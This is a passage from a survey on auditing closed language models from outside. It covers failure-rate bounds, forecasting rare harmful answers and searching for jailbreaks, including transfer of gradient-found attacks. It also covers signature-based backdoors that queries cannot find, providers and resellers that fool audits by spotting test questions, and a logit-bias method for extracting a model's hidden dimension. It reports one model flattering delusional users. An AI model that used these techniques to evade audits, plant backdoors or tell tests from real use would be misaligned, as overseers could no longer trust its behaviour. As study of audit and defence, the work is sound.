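where $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ tries. If 47 of 50 sets are unbiased, the interval runs from 83.5% to 98.7%. The bound of $3/n$ is a one-sided version of the same calculation. The two-sided version gives 1.2% instead of 1% for 300 clean queries, because it divides the 5% chance of error between the two ends.

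The prefixes came from three sources: random strings of tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and small changes to the model's embedding of a jailbreak. The first two can be used on closed models, but the third requires an open-weight model because the tester must feed in the altered embedding directly. Jailbreak mixtures and altered embeddings were especially effective at producing biased answers, and larger models were not consistently less biased.

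The certificate covers average behaviour over the chosen prefixes, so it is hardly affected by a very effective jailbreak that the program would almost never draw. The certificate also depends on the bias detector, which the user supplies. Within those limits, the method could also certify reliability under rewording if the tester replaced the demographic groups with paraphrases and counted a set as a success only when every answer was right.

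Certificates can prove that a model is bad as well as that it is good. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a programming language for writing such tests. They used it to show that Qwen-VL, an open-weight model that reads images, gave unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain. They argue that statistical certification from queries is the strongest guarantee available for deployed language models, because methods that analyse the weights don't scale to models of this size.

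### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The $3/n$ bound uses only the fact that no answer failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same queries by measuring how close each came to failing. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 and answers it once, the query's elicitation probability is about 0.1%.

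The forecast relies on a regularity among the riskiest queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log\bigl(-\log Q(n)\bigr) \approx c + d \log n$$

when $n$ is large. The program fits this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extends it to larger $n$. In practice, $-\log Q$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. If the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the exponent has halved. The forecast is then $10^{-2}$ for the riskiest in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the riskiest in 100,000.

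Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one query would elicit the instructions, among 10,000 to 90,000 queries to Claude models of 2024. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. How often a forecast is too low matters more for safety than its average error, because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

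They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so, like the simple bound, it fails when users change. It also assumes that the riskiest queries keep following the line beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked this only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and not against attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

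Most of these experiments used log-probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular text in one pass. Without them, an outside auditor has to sample each query repeatedly. Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. But a query that fails once in 1,000 tries will show no failures in 100 answers about 90% of the time. An outsider can therefore use the method only when some queries fail fairly often, because very rare failures provide little data for fitting a line.

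### Searching for the worst input

Sampling shows how a model responds to the queries people tend to send. Finding the worst input requires a search, which is much easier with gradients. For example, if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change one token in a 20-token prompt. A tester who has the weights can compute in one pass how a small shift at each position would affect the probability of a dangerous answer, and use this to rank all two million changes approximately. The tester then tries the few hundred most promising changes and repeats from the best one.

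With an API, the tester has to try changes one by one. If the API returns log-probabilities, the tester can see when a change raises the chance of a bad answer from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it returns only text, both prompts produce refusals, and the tester can't tell that the change helped. Testers can still use known jailbreaks, or have another language model write attacks and revise the ones that come closest to working. These searches can succeed, but when they fail, the tester can't tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor.

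A tester can partly get around this limit by using gradients to find inputs that make an open-weight model fail, then sending them to the closed one. Some may make the closed model fail too, because models trained on similar text can share weaknesses. An input that does so is direct evidence about the closed model, even though it was found using another. If none does, the closed model may have different weaknesses, or a filter may have blocked prompts that the network itself would have answered.

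Search and sampling also serve different purposes. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if it explores the wrong kind of prompt. A strange string of 20 tokens that defeats the safety training matters a lot if attackers can find and share it, but it hardly affects the reliability of a help desk that uses the model.

### Planted behaviour that queries cannot find

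*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can find by querying the classifier. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The model is accurate, but the company can get any application approved by altering a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount.

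The construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one in a reasonable time. The trainer takes a normal classifier $h$ and adds a signature check that treats part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $s$:

$$\tilde h(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{the planted answer} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ h(m, s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

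The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input without the secret key, an auditor would have to forge a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. Even an auditor who has already seen some of these inputs can't produce a new one.

The $3/n$ bound still holds for a model with the backdoor. Ordinary users will almost never type a valid signature, so 300 queries without a failure bound their failure rate at 1%. But this offers no protection against someone who has the key. Forecasting doesn't help either, because the model behaves normally when a signature is almost valid, so there are no near misses to measure.

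The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most of cryptography relies on this assumption, which nobody has proved or disproved. One-way functions could not exist if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Whether all such problems are easy to solve is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026.

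For two simple kinds of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights. These backdoors rely on stronger assumptions, which are also unproved. One assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

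The proofs concern classifiers, but the signature idea carries over easily to a closed language model, because the provider could put the signature check in ordinary software in front of the model without changing the weights. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) similarly argues that queries would not reveal a developer's manual edits to a model's parameters, whereas an audit that included the training data and code would.

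Outsiders have a harder time planting a backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. If the trigger is too hard to learn from those examples, the attack fails. Otherwise, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the trigger the same way. In experiments on four open-weight language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. This helps little in auditing a closed model, because the defender needs both the weights and examples of the trigger, and a dishonest provider can change the weights directly.

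### Providers that treat auditors differently

Everything so far assumes that the auditor gets the same answers as other users. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe a case in which this assumption apparently failed. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

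A provider that knows the audit questions may need to change very few answers to pass. Suppose a regulator checks whether a model approves two groups at similar rates, using 200 cases from each, and the gap is one percentage point over the limit. Changing two of the 400 answers brings the gap within the limit.

Asking the provider to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem, because the provider can lie. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. They proved that a user can't expose such a lie from one decision and its explanation, because the provider can always invent a lawful rule that fits that case. To expose it, the user has to find two profiles that differ only in the forbidden features and get different decisions. On a German credit dataset,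 finding such a pair with 99% confidence took 160 tries when four forbidden features were changed together, and 2,555 when only sex and marital status were. The provider may also notice the artificial profiles or limit the number of queries.

A provider can also behave well during the audit and change the model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the provider could switch to without changing its answers to the audit questions. The auditor can enforce consistent answers by asking the same questions again. Random sampling may not be enough to make an audit manipulation-proof. If an audit covers half of one group's cases and the model can answer the other half in any way, the provider can later shift that group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

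For flexible models, cleverer questions don't help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no choice of questions protects better than random sampling. The gap in approval rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. If the audit covers shares $s_1$ and $s_0$ of the possible inputs from the two groups, the width that remains possible is

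$$2 - (s_1 + s_0).$$

An audit of 10% of each group's inputs leaves 1.8. The experiments used small models on tabular data, but the result should be at least as discouraging for language models, because they are extremely flexible and any test covers almost none of their possible prompts. The answer is to retest regularly with new questions.

To catch a provider that falsifies answers during the audit, the auditor can include questions whose true answers they already know, perhaps because they have asked them anonymously through the public API. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues call these canaries. If the provider changes $m$ of $n$ answers and fails to recognise each canary with probability $q$, then $k$ canaries reveal the manipulation with probability

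$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

With two of 400 answers changed, five canaries and $q = 0.8$, this is only 2%.

Their protocol forces the provider to change more answers. The provider first answers 2,000 questions and commits to the results. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides the auditor's choices from the provider. By the paper's formula, changing about 220 of the 2,000 answers would give the provider a 95% chance of passing, and five canaries would then detect the manipulation about 37% of the time. The true detection rate may be lower, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, and fewer might also be enough. In tests on real datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But where one group made up only 8% of the data, detection stayed very unlikely even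 with 50 canaries.

The protocol needs the provider's cooperation, and it was tested on models that answer yes or no. With a language model, a changed answer to a canary proves little, because two runs can differ even when the provider is honest.

An outside auditor can make test queries resemble ordinary traffic by using normal accounts, writing the way customers write, spreading the queries over days and mixing them with unrelated requests, as far as the provider's terms allow. This won't help if the model itself can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The auditor can also send half the queries openly and half anonymously, assigned at random, and compare failure rates. If 300 open queries produce no failures and 300 anonymous queries produce nine, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.004. This is strong evidence that the two channels behave differently, but it doesn't prove deception, because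 the accounts may have had different default settings or reached different versions of the model.

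## Detecting a changed or substituted model

A sensitivity score describes a served system as it was when the auditor tested it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy at recognising prime numbers from 59.6% to 84.0% in the March 2023 version, but only from 51.0% to 51.1% in the June version. A sensitivity score for that instruction measured in March would have been wrong by June.

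### How a model changes under the same name

OpenAI points some model names, such as chat-latest, at new versions by design. A dated snapshot is more stable, but providers eventually retire it. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November, which gave auditors two months to finish or repeat any test. Gemini 3.5 Flash was still new when Kelly and colleagues wrote their prompt variants in June and July 2026, but Google retired it before their main test. Google redirected requests for the old model to its successor, so a script that still used the old name would have tested the new model.

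The software that runs a model can also change its answers while the name and version stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August, and a routine load-balancing change later raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The second occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question could get an answer containing Thai characters. The third sometimes dropped the most likely token. It depended on the batch size and on which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

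Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage, which the company blamed on noisy tests and on Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. Such a fault is also hard to detect from outside. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right 90% of the time on the correct servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, overall accuracy falls by 4.8 percentage points, and an auditor needs about 740 answers from before the fault and as many from during it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 0.8% do, accuracy falls by 0.24 points, and the auditor needs about 250,000 answers from each period.

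The first fault also affected users unevenly, because once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-ups tended to go to the same one. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. An auditor with a single account might therefore have seen no problem, or a far worse one than the average customer saw. Spreading queries over several accounts and sessions gives a more representative result, if the provider's terms allow it.

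A later set of problems left the API untouched. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced a month of complaints to three changes in the company's coding products. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A bug had also deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for over an hour. Finally, Anthropic had added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and, in most cases, final answers to 100 or fewer. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later tested the effect of each line in the prompt by removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. An auditor who monitored only the API would have correctly reported no change while users of the coding tool were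 getting worse answers.

Some changes are deliberate and announced. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic extended a watermark to Claude Opus 4.7, which had been on sale since April, and to two other models that customers were already using. An auditor who compares Opus 4.7's answers from October and December on an affected platform is comparing unmarked text with marked text. A sensitive enough test could report a changed model even if the weights are identical.

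### The study that raised the alarm

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the study compared known versions rather than discovering a secret change. GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. On an opinion survey, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June.

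In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the decline in capability that many people took it to prove. A model gets most of its capabilities from its initial training, which is very expensive and which the developer doesn't repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it affects which of those capabilities the model shows in response to a given prompt.

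The programs support their objection. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which made the output unusable as a program. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With only 50 problems, the rise could be due to chance, but it is certainly no sign of decline. A developer whose software ran the June output unedited would still have seen most of it fail.

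The result on prime numbers is harder to settle. The first version of the study tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was checking. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites and still found the drop in accuracy to 51.1%. The choice of numbers probably explains the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version could apparently identify these easier composites, while the June version no longer worked through the steps, and its average answer was four characters long, down from 638. This change is a real problem for anyone relying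 on the old prompt, but it doesn't show that the June version had lost the ability to work through the steps.

OpenAI employees acknowledged in July 2023 that, although most measures had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed between March and June. They also ran each version twice, and the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Auditors need these two figures to tell how much of the 27% was drift, meaning a change over time in the behaviour of a system that keeps its name.

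### Asking the same questions again

The simplest way to detect drift in a closed model is to ask it the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) put 1,000 questions to gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day from March 2023 and scored each answer by the share of its words that also appeared in a human reference answer. The score stayed near 0.296 from late March until 27 June, dropped to 0.246 on 28 June, and stayed there until the records ended in October. Within each period the daily average typically varied by about 0.002, so the drop was about 25 times the normal variation. There was also a smaller jump on 24 March.

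This method takes only time and money, not a copy of the model. It also dates the change to a single day, which helps when someone else has published a benchmark result from the same month. But a score based on shared words shows little about what changed. Tu and colleagues connected the jumps in scores to OpenAI's practice of reassigning the same model name to each new version. They knew about this practice from OpenAI and could not have inferred it from the scores.

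*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a much starker change in how ChatGPT responds to people who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. In one of these, the user had slept two hours and believed the building's elevators were responding to thought. Graders counted positive behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and negative ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and weighted each by its strength.

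An existing benchmark, SpiralBench, had run these 14 conversations in mid-August 2025 on gpt-5-chat-latest, a name OpenAI assigned to the version of GPT-5 then used in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues ran them again under the same name in early October. GPT-5 graded both runs. Negative behaviour outweighed positive behaviour about tenfold in August, but positive behaviour was clearly ahead in October. Human graders also scored the October conversations, giving 5.05 points per turn for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative.

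Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the October requests went through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. But GPT-4o was a good control. It was tested in the same two months with the same messages and grader, and it scored about the same both times. If a change in the simulated user or the grading had caused the reversal, it should have moved GPT-4o's scores too. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had updated the model behind the name, as its documentation allowed.

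A test result needs a date if the model name it refers to can point to different versions over time. Kirgis and colleagues go further, concluding that safety testing is practically useless when the system can change the next day. I think that overstates the problem, since GPT-4o hardly changed and a dated snapshot should be more stable than a name that can point to a new version. The choice between the chat product and the API also matters. In October, GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API endpoint that OpenAI offered for studying it.

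### Measuring drift against known noise

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, criticizes most drift studies for reporting a change without stating how small a change they could have detected. If a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, the reader needs to know how much the rate differs between two runs of an unchanged model. To calibrate his test, Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. He then creates drift of known strength by fine-tuning the model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and raises the harmful share in steps to find the point at which the test detects the change. When the test finds nothing, he reports how large a change it could have missed.

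His questions about a model's willingness to seek resources or accept being shut down come in groups of six paraphrases. He treats each group as one piece of evidence, for the same reason that Kelly and colleagues resampled whole families. With 30 groups per topic, the test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the grader, so adding questions helped more than a better grader would have. The drift was concentrated in a few topics, so a single score averaged over all of them would have missed it.

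Reasoning may make changes to a model harder to detect. One of the two small open-weight models Kaplan used, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers barely changed until 90% of the medical advice in its training was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan recommends testing both ways, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra no longer let customers turn reasoning off. If larger models behave similarly, an auditor who sees only answers given with reasoning on could miss a change until it is far advanced. Kaplan hasn't yet tried the method on a provider's real updates.

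The grader needs as much care as the questions. Kaplan points out that a grader's biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change. But a closed model used as a grader can drift too, and then its biases don't cancel. The auditor can avoid this by storing the answers and having one grader mark the old and new ones together in random order.

Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms. A daily test at the usual 5% level will raise about 18 a year on a model that never changes. A threshold of 0.1% reduces that to about one every three years, but the auditor then needs more answers per day to catch a change of the same size.

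Auditors could detect a changed model with far fewer queries if they could read its log-probabilities. Suppose an update moves the probability of one answer from 50% to 52%. An auditor who counts answers needs about 9,800 from before the update and 9,800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An auditor who can read the probability directly needs only a few one-word answers from each side, because the rounding errors described earlier might shift it by only half a percentage point. The method can be too sensitive, since moving the same weights to different chips may also shift the probabilities slightly. The larger obstacle is that OpenAI's leading models no longer return log-probabilities while they reason, so the method works mostly on older and smaller models.

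### Is this the model it claims to be?

Drift is a change in one service over time. A customer may also want to compare two services at the same time, for example an official API and a cheaper company that claims to offer the same model. The concern there is model substitution, where a seller charges for an expensive model and answers some or all requests with a cheaper one. Comparing one service at two times and comparing two services are both two-sample problems in statistics. The auditor collects two sets of answers to the same prompts and tests whether one random process could have produced both.

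Gao, Liang and Guestrin gave the problem this form in 2024 under the name model equality testing. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both services and compares the answers using the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the trusted service, $z$ and $z'$ are two from the suspect one, and $k$ measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their tokens match. If the services are the same, answers are as similar between services as within each one, so the result is zero apart from noise.

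When asked for Richard Feynman's birthplace in one word, the genuine model might answer "Queens" 80% of the time and "Manhattan" 20%, while a cheap substitute gives each answer half the time. Two genuine answers match 68% of the time, two substitute answers 50%, and one of each 50%, so the discrepancy is $0.68 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.18$. If the seller uses the substitute for only a tenth of its requests, "Queens" comes back 77% of the time and the discrepancy falls a hundredfold, to 0.0018. The discrepancy shrinks with the square of the substituted share, so a seller who uses the substitute for only a small share of requests is hard to catch.

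#### The rank-based test

Sending the same prompt many times is expensive and looks suspicious. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service and works with ordinary user questions. The auditor runs the genuine model on their own machine, generates many answers to the same prompt, and scores every answer, including the service's, by how the genuine model ranks its tokens. The model's most likely token at each position has rank 1, the next most likely has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer with many unlikely tokens gets a high score.

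The suspect answer's position among the genuine ones is what matters. If it scores higher than 97 of 100 genuine answers, its position is 0.97. When the services are the same, the positions $r$ over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are, with the $n$ positions sorted from lowest to highest:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

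The test raises an alarm when an honest service would produce such a large value less than 5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues tried it on models with less precise weights, extra fine-tuning or a hidden prompt that undid their safety training, and on complete replacements. With the same number of queries, it detected more of these cases than the discrepancy test did.

#### Honest services that differ

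Both tests may wrongly flag an honest company. Companies that host an open-weight model choose their own temperature, add default system prompts, and sometimes penalise repeated words, usually without documenting any of it. These settings can make their answers differ from the single fixed reference used for comparison. The company TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) to address this problem. Honest changes in settings tend to make all of a service's answers somewhat more or less probable under the genuine model, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that stand out.

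The auditor collects one answer to each of, say, 200 prompts and runs the genuine model over the text. For each token, the model gives a surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the token's probability, and the surprisal it would expect on average. The score of an answer is its total excess over the expected amount, divided by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

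If the expected total is 45, the standard deviation 6 and the actual total 66, then $z$ is 3.5. The program first picks the temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. Then it counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 0.3 of every 200 answers from the genuine model will score that high on average. The alarm threshold comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and taking the strictest requirement among them.

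On 26 services that hosted Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it with no known peculiarities, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request style. It failed completely in one combination, where the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform, and the requests used ordinary user settings. At a 10% share, the test never detected this substitute, even with 400 requests. An older version of the same model is an obvious choice for a seller who wants to save money.

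TokenRhythm calibrated adapted versions of the two earlier tests on the same range of honest configurations, and neither ever detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Because the company designed the comparison and included its own method, this result is best taken to show only that those tests lose their power when the threshold must also allow for honest variation. That allowance was necessary because one model's developer applied a strong repetition penalty on its own service, which *API-TAIL* would have flagged if the calibration had left such penalties out.

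#### Fingerprints from half-known facts

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both require the weights, so neither works on a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the official API as the reference, and records the official model's answers to questions about numerical facts at the edge of its knowledge. Common facts don't distinguish models, because all models know them. The most obscure facts don't work either, because the model guesses, and its answers agree only 39% to 45% of the time. In between are facts for which a model reliably repeats one answer, right or wrong, that other models often don't give. In tests with four models, each gave its recorded answer to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answer 44% to 79% of the time.

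The auditor keeps only questions that the official model answers consistently under several settings, then asks them all again to measure how often its answers change. Suppose they change on 20 of 200 questions. Fang and colleagues take the upper end of a 99% confidence bound on that rate, here about 16%, as the most disagreement an honest seller should show. The auditor then asks the suspect service the same 200 questions and raises an alarm if there are a little over 40 mismatches. A different model whose answers differ on 40% of the questions would produce about 80.

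Across 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, though so few trials are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. In another experiment, which varied system prompts, temperatures and other settings, it detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the reference answers were ready.

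The basic version is weaker against partial substitution. In the example with 200 questions, a seller who used the substitute for a fifth of its requests would produce about 32 mismatches and usually escape detection. Fang and colleagues added a version that asks every question twice and compares the results in small batches with those from a fresh check of the official model. In simulations where 15% of requests went to a substitute, this version detected it 95% of the time.

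### Unofficial resellers

Resellers buy access to many models and sell it through their own API. Customers can't see which model answered, and the price gap between the best and the cheapest models gives resellers an incentive to substitute a cheaper one. When Fang and colleagues tested 28 model endpoints on six such platforms, seven did not match the official model, and most of the mismatches involved expensive closed models. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, because if all 28 endpoints served the official model and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, seven or more alarms would occur less than once in 1,000 such surveys.

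A mismatch still doesn't prove fraud, because the reseller might have added a long system prompt that affects the recall of facts, or be serving an older version by mistake. A dishonest reseller could also produce a match by recognising the test questions, forwarding them to the genuine model, and answering everything else with a cheaper one. A provider can deceive a regulator in the same way. Fang and colleagues make this harder by generating fresh questions that resemble ordinary trivia, but they don't claim protection against a reseller that can recognise every one.

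A sensitivity study that reaches a closed model through an unofficial reseller may be measuring the wrong model, or a mixture of two. If the reseller chooses the model based on the prompt, differences between the models could even be mistaken for an effect of wording. Using the official API costs more but rules out substitution by a reseller.

### When the provider holds the only copy

An auditor of an open-weight model can settle most disputes by running the weights. With a closed model, the only references are the provider's own API and any answers the auditor has stored. The official API is a good reference for checking a reseller's model. To check whether the provider has changed the official model itself, the auditor has only the stored answers, because any change the provider makes also changes what the API returns.

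An auditor can't collect more answers from a model after it has changed or been retired. If they stored 20 answers to a prompt and 17 were correct, the old model's estimated accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about eight points, and collecting answers from the new model won't reduce it. It is therefore better to store many answers while the model is available, along with the exact request, the date and the product.

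A model may also pass an identity test when its sensitivity score no longer holds. Fang and colleagues designed their fingerprint to ignore changes in system prompts and temperature, because a reseller can make such changes without being dishonest. But these changes can still affect how the model responds to reworded input. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that changed the quality of the answers, but presumably not which half-known facts the model could recall. To find out whether a sensitivity score still holds, the auditor has to repeat part of the sensitivity test.

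If the new results differ, outside tests can narrow down the cause but rarely establish it. A change that appears under a moving name but not in a dated snapshot suggests a new version. A change on only one platform points to the serving software. In August 2025, for instance, a fault that put Thai characters into Claude's answers affected Anthropic's own API but not the same models on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Running the same script and grader on an open-weight model on the auditor's own machine shows whether the measurement has changed rather than the model.

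Outside tests cannot determine whether a provider lowered a model's quality deliberately. A provider that secretly switched to a cheaper configuration at busy times could produce the same pattern of answers as one with a faulty router. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and it attributed the 2025 problems to bugs alone. Customers noticed the declines in 2025 and 2026, but they learned the causes only because Anthropic investigated and published them.

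## Inferring hidden design and training from outputs

Providers of closed models rarely disclose how large a model is or what text they trained it on, and they hide the reasoning that customers pay for. Outsiders can infer some of this from outputs, but the most precise methods need token scores rather than text.

### Model size from the scores

Just before a language model scores the tokens in its vocabulary, it represents the prompt as a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix with one row per token to produce the scores, called logits. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while the hidden dimension is only a few thousand, so the logits can't all vary independently.

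In this toy model, the vocabulary has four tokens and the hidden dimension is two. The columns of the second matrix are the hidden states for three prompts, and the columns of the third are their logits:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&4\\1&3&-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&4\\1&3&-3\\3&4&1\\1&-2&7\end{pmatrix}$$

The third column of logits is three times the first minus twice the second. The logits for any other prompt would also be a linear combination of the first two columns, because every hidden state is a linear combination of the first two. The number of independent columns is the rank of the matrix, here 2. An outsider who sees only the logits can therefore work out the hidden dimension by collecting columns until the rank stops rising.

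With a real model, rounding errors keep the extra columns from being exact mixtures, so Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the columns vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On a toy model of width 64, Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, still recovered the right width after adding noise about as large as the logits.

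#### Getting the scores out of an API

Commercial APIs don't return all the logits, but in 2023 some returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a "logit bias" to any token's score. If a user adds a large bias $B$ to token $i$, it appears in the top five next to the token $R$ that was already the likeliest. The difference between their log-probabilities $y$ then gives the difference between their original logits $z$:

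$$z_i - z_R = (y_i - y_R) - B.$$

Each query reveals the scores of four tokens this way, so a full set of 100,000 scores for one prompt takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the hidden dimension takes fewer queries, because the auditor needs scores for slightly more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions, not for the whole vocabulary.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the hidden dimensions of five of its models. They found 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. They also measured two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions but asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

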